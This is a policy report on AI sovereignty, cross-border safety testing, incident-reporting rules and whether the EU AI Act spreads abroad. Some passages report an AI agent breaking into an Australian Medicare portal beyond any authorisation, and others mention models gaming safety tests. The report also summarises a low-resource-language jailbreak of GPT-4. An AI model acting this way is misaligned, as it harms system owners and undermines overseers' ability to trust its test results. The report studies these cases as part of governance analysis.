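Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could control everything it needs for AI. They divide AI into layers, from minerals, energy and chips up to models and applications, and find that a few firms or countries dominate many of the lower layers. A government can remove one dependence and run into another. Japan has built public supercomputers and trained a Japanese language model largely on them, but it imports many of the chips. Despite its rules, the EU imports more than 80% of its technology.

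A country can own computing infrastructure without fully controlling it, as in the United Arab Emirates. Under a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company close to the state, the Emirates keep the physical infrastructure while Microsoft runs the operations and handles much of the compliance. The country gets advanced computing on its own soil, but an American company makes many of the decisions about its use.

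China is the strongest counterexample. It shut out foreign competitors, supported its own companies and invested heavily for years, and it now has leading firms in almost every layer. Its success is hard to copy because it had an enormous home market and a state willing to spend and censor on a vast scale. Its data rules were introduced alongside these other policies, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. Despite its success, American chip controls exposed its continued dependence on foreign chip technology.

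The Brookings report bases its argument on how concentrated each layer is today. It doesn't measure whether countries became less dependent after adopting sovereignty policies, so it can show that complete independence is unrealistic but not how much a particular measure helps. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC donate to Brookings, and the report's advice to manage interdependence suits companies that sell across borders. The report states that the donations did not influence its findings, and the concentration it describes is real regardless of who funded the research.

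It advises working out which dependencies would do the most harm if they were cut off, and making those suppliers easier to replace. For the hospital in Nairobi, that might mean signing a contract that lets it move its records elsewhere in a usable format, and keeping a backup model with published weights, which nobody abroad could switch off.

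## When do data sovereignty and shared safety standards conflict?

A shared safety standard depends on people in one country being able to examine evidence from another, such as a model's training data, the model itself, records of how people used it, or incident reports. Data sovereignty gives states a claim to keep this material at home, so it can conflict with the standard. But companies and security agencies also withhold a lot of safety evidence that data law would let them share.

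### Auditing training data

Suppose a Kenyan testing institute wants to examine the data used to train Heron, the invented American model. If the questions in a safety test appeared in that data, Heron may have memorised the answers, and a good score would be weak evidence that it is safe. The institute might also look for laboratory instructions that could help someone make a weapon, or for text that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave later.

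Data transfer rules restrict some of this work. Text from the web is full of personal data, so a company that keeps a copy in Dublin needs a lawful ground for sending it to Nairobi. A Chinese developer might need to pass a government security assessment before sending its data abroad. These rules mainly restrict moving the data, though, so the Kenyan auditors could fly to Dublin and read it there.

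The company would probably still refuse for commercial reasons, because its choice of data is a trade secret and the data may contain evidence for lawsuits. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives the example of the Pile, a dataset that includes pirated e-books and that Nvidia, Apple and Anthropic have allegedly used. If a company let a safety auditor inspect such a dataset, the auditor could later be called as a witness in a copyright case.

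Companies can also cite privacy when regulators seek access to data. When the EU consulted on its draft AI Act, Google argued for prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of using data while exposing less of it. According to Yew and Judge, Google added that doing so would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft required.

### Letting a foreign regulator test the model

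A regulator that can only chat with Heron sees what any customer sees. That isn't enough for a serious test, because models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, as Bengio and colleagues report. Testers may therefore want a version without safeguards, a record of the model's intermediate reasoning, or even its weights.

Few laws stop a foreign regulator from using a company's ordinary chatbot, and China's proposed export controls would not restrict that access. Access to the model's weights is more likely to face legal limits. The US order that took two Anthropic models out of service in June 2026 showed that export controls can cut off access at short notice. The company also has a commercial reason to refuse to share the weights, since anyone who copies them has the product.

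A government may block a test that is legal and commercially acceptable because it doesn't want a rival to learn what its best national model can do. The tester may also have secrets to protect. If British officials want to know whether Heron can reconstruct classified details of a nuclear weapon, they can't simply send their questions to a company in California. Data protection law has little bearing on these conflicts, because tests of dangerous capabilities rarely need real people's data.

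### Logs of misuse

A criminal in Brazil might use Heron to plan an attack on a bank and a Chinese model to write the code. Each company would see only part of the crime. To link the two parts, investigators would need both companies' logs, including what the user typed, when, and from which account.

Data law is the main obstacle here. The logs are personal data, so European transfer rules apply to any that Heron's maker keeps in Dublin, and the Chinese company would need official approval to give its logs to foreign police. Privacy law also discourages companies from keeping logs longer than they need to, though misuse may not be discovered until months later.

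End-to-end encryption makes some logs unreadable by hiding messages even from the company carrying them. Yew and Judge point out that this saves the company the cost of answering government requests. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no log at all.

Companies can share warning signs without sharing conversations. Heron's maker could tell its Chinese counterpart which malicious code or server address to look for. That might stop the next attack, but a prosecutor trying to identify the attacker would still need the account records, which usually have to be requested through a legal assistance treaty.

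### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards of its public products.

Australia's parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

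The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through a public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only after an autonomous agent was involved in a July cyberattack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the company began to review its own earlier activity. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August the security team had documented the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays press reports and company statements, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. The company later said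 it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began verifying its claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

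Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the UN General Assembly on 23 September (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

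About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office learned of it. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to send the email, and Australian officials then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's own department (PM&C) calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and was poorly prepared to recognise a new kind of incident.

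There is no sign that a data sovereignty rule caused any of the delay. OpenAI's email described the weakness without including anyone's personal data, and the company could have sent a shorter warning in August. Australia had no specific rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents by a deadline.

### How soon to report, and what

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

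The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

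If each clock had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Time allowed | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| California | 15 days | 27 August |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three deadlines, but none of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A duty to monitor agents while they work might have helped more.

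The Californian and European rules also probably did not cover the breach. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the agent hurt nobody. The EU's duties apply to models that a company offers in the Union, and this model was internal. Even if California's emergency services office had received a report, SB 53 would not have required anyone to tell Australia. The office may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government.

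On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, Yoshua Bengio told a high-level UN Security Council meeting in New York that the world needed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records similar requests from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for accurate, rapid reporting and secure channels for sharing new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

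Agreeing on a definition of an incident will be harder than agreeing that one is needed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group with Chinese and British leaders, defines an incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or loss of property. The Medicare breach is a borderline case under that definition. Australia's review instead recommends considering a duty to report cyber incidents involving agents and "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Such a duty would cover the breach even if it harmed nobody.

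A definition based on behaviour gives earlier warning of faults that might do more damage next time. It would also produce far more reports, and an agency that checks its inbox once a day could easily miss the serious ones. Governments would therefore need a severity scale and enough staff to use it. The World Internet Conference study assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

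The contents of a report can cause conflict too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested at the UN meeting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Researchers could learn a lot from them. But a full trace of the Medicare breach would probably contain instructions for breaking into the portal and the non-public data the agent took. Australia would have good reason to stop OpenAI from sending the trace to every other government, at least until it had repaired the server.

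A company may also fear that a frank report will become evidence against it. Australia's review therefore recommends considering protections for developers that report early. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the comparison with Australia's "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. But the review also suggests a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Protection that is too broad could shield a negligent company, while companies with too little protection may wait for legal advice before warning anyone.

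### Findings that governments keep secret

Some safety knowledge is itself dangerous. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

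Before publishing their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December, the two companies told the US government about weaknesses they had found. In the statement, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause and described no immediate threat to the public.

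Banks in Nairobi and New York may rely on the same cryptography, so both would benefit from fixing a flaw in it. But details of the flaw could also help a thief attack either bank. Security researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty product privately and publish once a fix is ready. That is harder for a cryptographic method that thousands of products use, because no single company can fix them all and replacing the method may take years.

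The obstacle here is political, because the United States has security reasons to limit who knows, although no privacy rule prevents the companies from telling Kenya. The National Security Agency gathers foreign intelligence, so other governments may worry that it could exploit a weakness before they hear about it. There is no public evidence that it has done so in this case. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy can allow time for repairs, but it helps countries that have not been told only if someone uses that time to prepare fixes for them.

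On 10 November, Australia published the 18 recommendations from the review of the Medicare breach but withheld the full report. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Other governments could therefore see what Australia planned to change before they could read its account of what had gone wrong.

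### Where sovereignty helps safety

A shared test can miss local dangers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages that are rare online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows why a certificate based on English tests might not protect people in Kenya or South Africa. A local institute is more likely to know which languages, slang and scams to test.

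Testing at home also lets a government check what a company says about its own product. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models and to penalise companies that don't allow this. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough people with the right skills. The World Internet Conference study found that most of its 24 countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

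A country can also refuse a product. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. A refusal, unlike a foreign fine, takes effect even if the company has no office or money in the country, although determined users can get around a block.

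Australia could not have directly stopped the agent in the Medicare case by refusing a product, because OpenAI had never offered that model to Australians and the agent reached the portal over the internet. But OpenAI sells other products in Australia, and the government can use access to that market to demand safer conduct elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), companies operating in Australia will have to follow the new rules. The review also advises encouraging AI firms to do research and training there, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

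### Testing without handing over secrets

The simplest way to avoid a transfer is to send the tester to the developer. Kenyan officials could test Heron on the company's computers in California, and the weights would stay there. This works for a few large tests but is expensive to repeat after every update. The company also controls the equipment and can see the questions, so it could prepare the model for them before the next test. Export law may still apply, since the United States can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

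A secure computing environment can let testers evaluate a company's model while hiding each side's secrets from the other. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The company loads its encrypted model weights, the testers load their encrypted questions, and only the results both sides agreed to release come out. The chip also produces a signed statement of which program it ran.

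Both sides still have to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from sealed memory, and a government that distrusts American hardware won't trust an American chip's signature. The signature also can't show by itself that the model the company tested is the one it sells. To show that, the chip has to record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and someone has to check that the servers customers use run weights with the same fingerprint.

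Some tests need sensitive local data, and these can travel to the data instead. Suppose hospitals in three countries want to know how often Heron misreads a medical scan. Each runs the same test on its own patients' records and sends back only the totals:

| Country | Scans tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Brazil | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Germany | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
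| All three | 10,000 | 470 | 4.7% |

No scan crosses a border, but the test program has to run the same way at every hospital, and whoever combines the hospitals' counts has to trust them. The combined figure would also hide how badly Heron performs in Kenya, so the agreement should require separate results for each country.

Even totals can reveal details about a person. If a hospital publishes its error count before and after adding one patient, anyone can work out whether Heron misread that patient's scan. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the count. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy but more noise. In the standard method for a count, the average size of the noise is 1/ε.

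With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the count is wrong by two on average. That shifts the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points for Kenya's 1,000 scans, which hardly matters, but by 20 points for a rare disease with only ten scans, which makes the result almost useless. Privacy protection reduces accuracy most in tests on small groups, which are often the groups that a large foreign test has already missed.

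Removing personal data from incident reports is easier. A first warning can include the system, the time, the weakness and whether the danger continues, and the details can be sent later through a secure channel. OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained most of this information. But removing names doesn't make a description of an unrepaired weakness safe to publish, and it prevents two companies from discovering that the same person has misused both of their models.

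### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition would spare countries from repeating every test. If Britain had tested Heron for its ability to help make biological weapons, Kenya could accept the British result and spend its own money on tests in Swahili. No patient records or model weights would have to be sent to Kenya.

The countries would first need rules that fit together. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) call this regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. For example, several governments might write the same technical standard into their laws. They distinguish this from technical interoperability, which means the systems themselves can connect. The two often depend on each other, since Kenya can't use a British test result if its software can't read the file or its officials don't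 know which version of Heron was tested.

Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American laws and regulations, and argue that companies no longer know which to follow. One lesson they draw from other industries is to settle definitions and measurements early. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, and large technology companies would save money if countries' rules matched, though smaller firms would benefit too.

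Recognising a test result commits a country to less than recognising another government's decision. Suppose British testers make 200 attempts to get dangerous advice from an AI system called Heron and succeed four times, a rate of 2%. Britain might allow sales if the rate is below 5%, while Kenya might require a rate below 1%. Kenya could then trust the British result and still refuse to allow sales.

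If Kenya had agreed to accept every British certificate, it would have given up that choice. It would also have depended on the most lenient country in the scheme, because companies could have sought their certificates there. Governments can reduce this danger by inspecting one another's laboratories, repeating a sample of tests and keeping the right to suspend recognition, but only if they have testers of their own. Tests also go out of date whenever a company updates its model, so a certificate needs to list which changes require a new test.

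### Can these tools help companies avoid regulation?

Yew and Judge argue that privacy technology and safety evaluations can also weaken regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoidance, which reduces the burden an existing law places on a company, and change, which influences what future laws will require. Wu wrote in 2003 about file-sharing services that programmers had designed to get around copyright law.

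Privacy technology can help companies avoid regulation. A company might replace personal records with synthetic data, meaning computer-generated data that resembles them, and argue that consent rules no longer apply. Cloud companies also advertise encryption as a way to achieve data sovereignty, although American providers remain subject to the CLOUD Act.

In its 2024 comments on SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, Anthropic argued that the immaturity of the science of evaluations "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments towards voluntary commitments and make companies the authorities on what counts as safe.

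They don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people, and a tool can protect people while weakening regulation. Encryption that lets a company avoid answering subpoenas also protects its users from thieves. Whether a safety tool weakens regulation depends largely on who controls it. If a developer chooses the tests, runs them in its own secure environment and decides which results to publish, the regulator gains very little. The same environment would strengthen the regulator if the law let officials choose the questions, see the failures and punish developers that refuse to take part.

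Anthropic was right that the science of evaluation was immature, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found serious weaknesses in testing. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but a weaker one against giving regulators access, because they can't improve tests they can't run. Incident reports don't need a mature science either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state later passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents without prescribing a particular test.

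## Can one jurisdiction's AI rules spread to the rest of the world?

Mutual recognition requires governments to agree, but rules can also spread without an agreement when foreign companies or parliaments adopt them for their own reasons. Bradford (2012) named this process in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that only the EU could unilaterally set global rules across many areas of law.

The effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, companies change a product to meet EU rules and then sell the same product everywhere, even though no other country's law has changed. In the de jure form, other countries pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already pays to comply with an EU rule may want its own government to impose similar requirements on competitors that don't export.

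Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* also counts extraterritorial law as a Brussels effect, but it is useful to distinguish such law from the de facto effect. If the maker of Heron, the invented American model, follows EU rules for users in Paris, it is obeying the law. The de facto effect starts when it gives users in Nairobi the same protection without being legally required to.

### Bradford's five conditions

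Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out when this should happen:

- The market is so large that foreign companies won't give it up.
- The government has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and power to write rules and enforce them.
- It makes its rules stricter than other countries' rules, so a product that meets them is usually legal elsewhere too.
- The rules apply to inelastic targets, which can't move away to escape them. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can go abroad.
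- The product is non-divisible, meaning that a company can't make separate versions for different markets, or would lose money by doing so.

The GDPR is the usual precedent for one jurisdiction's rules spreading to others. After it, many websites began asking visitors everywhere for consent to use their data, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards worldwide. The law also inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil. But it had little effect on Clearview AI, which ignored its European fines.

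Governments had an incentive to copy the GDPR because comparable privacy law makes it easier to receive data from Europe. Copying the AI Act brings no such benefit. Crum adds that the GDPR dealt with a fairly familiar problem, whereas regulators are still unsure what the risks of AI are and which rules would reduce them.

### What the AI Act asks of foreign companies

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and business users of AI systems if the system's output "is used in the Union", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

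*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the Act's introduction refers more narrowly to output "intended to be used" in the EU. Suppose a recruiter in Nairobi uses Heron to rank candidates for a Kenyan employer, which later forwards the ranking to its German parent company. The recruiter never intended anyone in Europe to use it. The Act seems to apply under the binding article but not under the introduction.

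The duties under the EU's AI Act depend on the product. Makers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious dangers, and report serious incidents. Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, need risk management, records and human oversight. The Act also bans a few practices. A large company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

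Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* notes that foreign suppliers must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone they can reach. The Act exempts systems for military or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

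### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had started. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are talking to a chatbot; fines for makers of general-purpose models |
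| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

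The EU also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes give businesses more time but do not materially reduce the work. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

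A less visible exemption for existing designs may matter more to foreign manufacturers. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the rules take effect, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so it helps the maker of a medical scanner more than a company that rewrites its software every few months.

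### How well AI meets the conditions

The EU has about 450 million consumers, so the first condition holds for most large AI companies. Its regulatory capacity is less certain. The 2026 law gave the Commission's AI Office more power over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but the missing standards show how hard it is to turn the Act into detailed requirements.

EU rules are also not always the strictest. Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027. New York's new deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter than the EU code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that wanted one procedure for the whole world would have to combine parts of the New York and EU rules.

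The Act meets the condition of inelastic targets fairly well, because its duties apply to developers that serve European customers, wherever they train their models. But a developer can choose not to serve those customers. In 2024 Meta did not license its image-reading Llama 3.2 models to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained those models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to be more willing to leave the EU market if compliance made a product so expensive or so much worse that many customers stopped buying it.

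### Can a model have a European version?

Non-divisibility is the hardest condition to judge, because a company can vary some parts of an AI product by country much more cheaply than others.

A company gains by following an EU rule everywhere if keeping a separate European version would cost more than applying the rule outside Europe. The second cost includes any sales the company would lose. Here are some invented figures for Heron, in millions of euros a year:

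| EU requirement | Cost of a separate version | Cost of applying it everywhere | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove certain images from the training data | 300 | 40 | One version |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | One version |
| Switch off emotion recognition at work | 1 | 60 | A European version |

Removing images only for Europe would be expensive because the company would have to train Heron twice. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", a split that begins early in development and leaves the company maintaining two products. The company might be able to switch off emotion recognition just for European accounts.

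The effect of the EU's new ban on sexual images outside Europe depends on how companies comply. The regulation suggests several safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The first two change the model weights, so they would also protect the woman in Nairobi from the earlier example. A filter might run only for users in Europe, and if it worked well enough, the company could satisfy the ban without protecting people elsewhere.

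If the company runs a safety test to see whether Heron's weights can help someone make biological weapons, the result also applies to the same weights in Kenya. But Kenyans benefit only if the company fixes the problems it finds, and does so in every version of Heron.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 analysis of the draft law, similarly distinguishes between kinds of business. LinkedIn's job recommendation systems learn from a worldwide network of users, so it would be hard to run them under different rules in different regions. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client can limit its compliance to European clients. Factories are less flexible than software firms because a second production line is expensive, so the analysis predicts the clearest global effect in physical products that contain AI.

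*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says, without giving examples, that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws with Europe-only versions of their products. But it argues that separate AI governance for each market may prove too complicated.

### The 2022 forecast and the evidence since

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of the Act would spread in both forms. They thought the high-risk rules would cover 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to apply some of these rules worldwide, especially for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but expected less effect on credit scoring because its markets are more regional.

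Nobody can yet say whether they were right about these rules, which haven't taken effect. They did anticipate that lawmakers might add duties for general-purpose models, and those duties now apply. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act, but Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, found that China had largely followed its own path.

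The most widely quoted newer evidence is a 2026 analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation of 2,973 companies. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. That sounds like a lot, but few companies cited it at all:

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
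| All companies studied | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% of those | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act in it | 53% of those | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% of those | 96 |

So only about 3% of the sample were non-EU companies that cited the Act. The foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based". American companies made up 35% of the non-EU group, or roughly 34 companies.

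A citation shows that someone in the company has noticed the law and thinks it worth mentioning to investors or customers, but not that the company changed a product. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many may have one, because the Act covers foreign firms that sell in Europe. Those firms would cite it even without a Brussels effect.

The data come from companies' public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they are better evidence of companies' policies than of their practices. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies in the same project conducted no AI impact assessments. A more direct test would be to send Heron the same harmful requests from accounts in Paris and Nairobi and compare the answers. If a safeguard that only EU law required worked equally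 well in both cities, that would be much better evidence that the law's effect had spread beyond the EU.

Hajdari also reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code for general-purpose models, partly to keep access to the European market. This matters more for safety than citations do, because these companies make some of the most capable models. But they may not follow the same practices outside Europe.

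### Which countries copied the Act?

Few parliaments have closely copied the EU's AI rules. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, surveyed other countries' laws in 2025, and Almada discusses some of the same cases.

| Place | What it took from the EU | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Two AI laws that echo the Act | In force, but analysts doubted that the state could enforce them |
| Brazil | A bill that sorts AI by risk, with more emphasis on rights | The Senate approved it in December 2024; it was before the lower house in 2025 |
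| Canada | A similar bill, introduced in 2022 | It lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025 |
| South Korea | The language of risk and transparency | Passed in December 2024, without the EU's heavy checks before launch |
| Colorado | Duties for high-risk systems | Adopted in 2024 |

Counting "EU-inspired" laws can mislead, as South Korea's law shows. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), less than a thousandth of the EU's €35 million. A company that would rebuild its product to avoid the European fine might just pay the Korean one.

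Norway is adopting the EU AI Act, but mainly because it takes part in the EU's single market. Switzerland chose to make smaller changes to its existing laws rather than copy the Act. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand also preferred lighter approaches.

CEPA blames the Act's complexity and the high costs it imposes before a product can go on sale. Almada adds that many countries lack the experts to apply such a law, and that some want to develop their own rules as a matter of digital sovereignty. Companies that might once have lobbied for EU-style rules at home may instead lobby against them, particularly if they can make a separate version of their product for Europe.

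Crum thinks experimentalist governance describes how AI rules spread better than the Brussels effect does. In this theory, governments facing an uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another and borrow what works. The EU's decision to revise its own law after two years fits the theory fairly well. But the EU acted mainly because its standards were late and businesses complained, so the revision is weak evidence that it was learning from other countries.

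### What a copy might leave out

Some critics worry about what would happen if the Act spread. According to Crum, they argue that it tries to protect fundamental rights with methods designed for product safety.

Product safety regulation works by estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, then reducing the risk to an acceptable level. This approach suits a lift with faulty brakes but is harder to apply to discrimination. Suppose a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accuses 100 of 10,000 claimants, and all 100 belong to a minority of 500 people. The error rate is 1% overall but 20% for that minority, and an average that looks acceptable doesn't make their treatment fair. Some rights, such as the right to challenge a decision, have no error rate to measure.

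Under the Act, most companies with high-risk systems check their own compliance. People in Europe can still rely on privacy law, equality law and the courts. A country that copied the Act without such laws would require the same paperwork but give people much less protection. Its government could then cite the "European standard" to resist citizens' demands for stronger rights.

This is a reason for governments to copy the EU's Act selectively. A government can borrow the risk categories and improve on the rest, as in Brazil's bill, which Almada describes as reinforcing the rights side of the EU's approach. The EU's Act also requires companies to look for bias in high-risk systems, so its product-safety design still allows some attention to cases like the one above.

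### American, Chinese and technical routes

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter AI laws than the EU, though they mentioned that California's rules might spread to the rest of the country. California and New York have since passed laws for frontier developers, and a safety plan that covers a model during development may protect users everywhere.

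The United States can influence AI use abroad without strict laws. When American companies decide what their models refuse to do, those decisions affect users in countries that had no say in them. The US government can also use export rules to control who gets a model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but such rules don't by themselves give other countries a safety standard to follow.

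Washington can also use its power to stop EU rules from spreading. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. Crum reports that American pressure, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act.

China's domestic rules are less likely to spread through the market, because companies often already make separate products for China. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Chinese exports might have more influence. A Chinese model with published weights comes with the behavior its developer trained into it, including any refusal to discuss topics that Beijing censors. But anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, so the model spreads more easily than the rules do. Governments that share Beijing's aims may also copy Chinese law.

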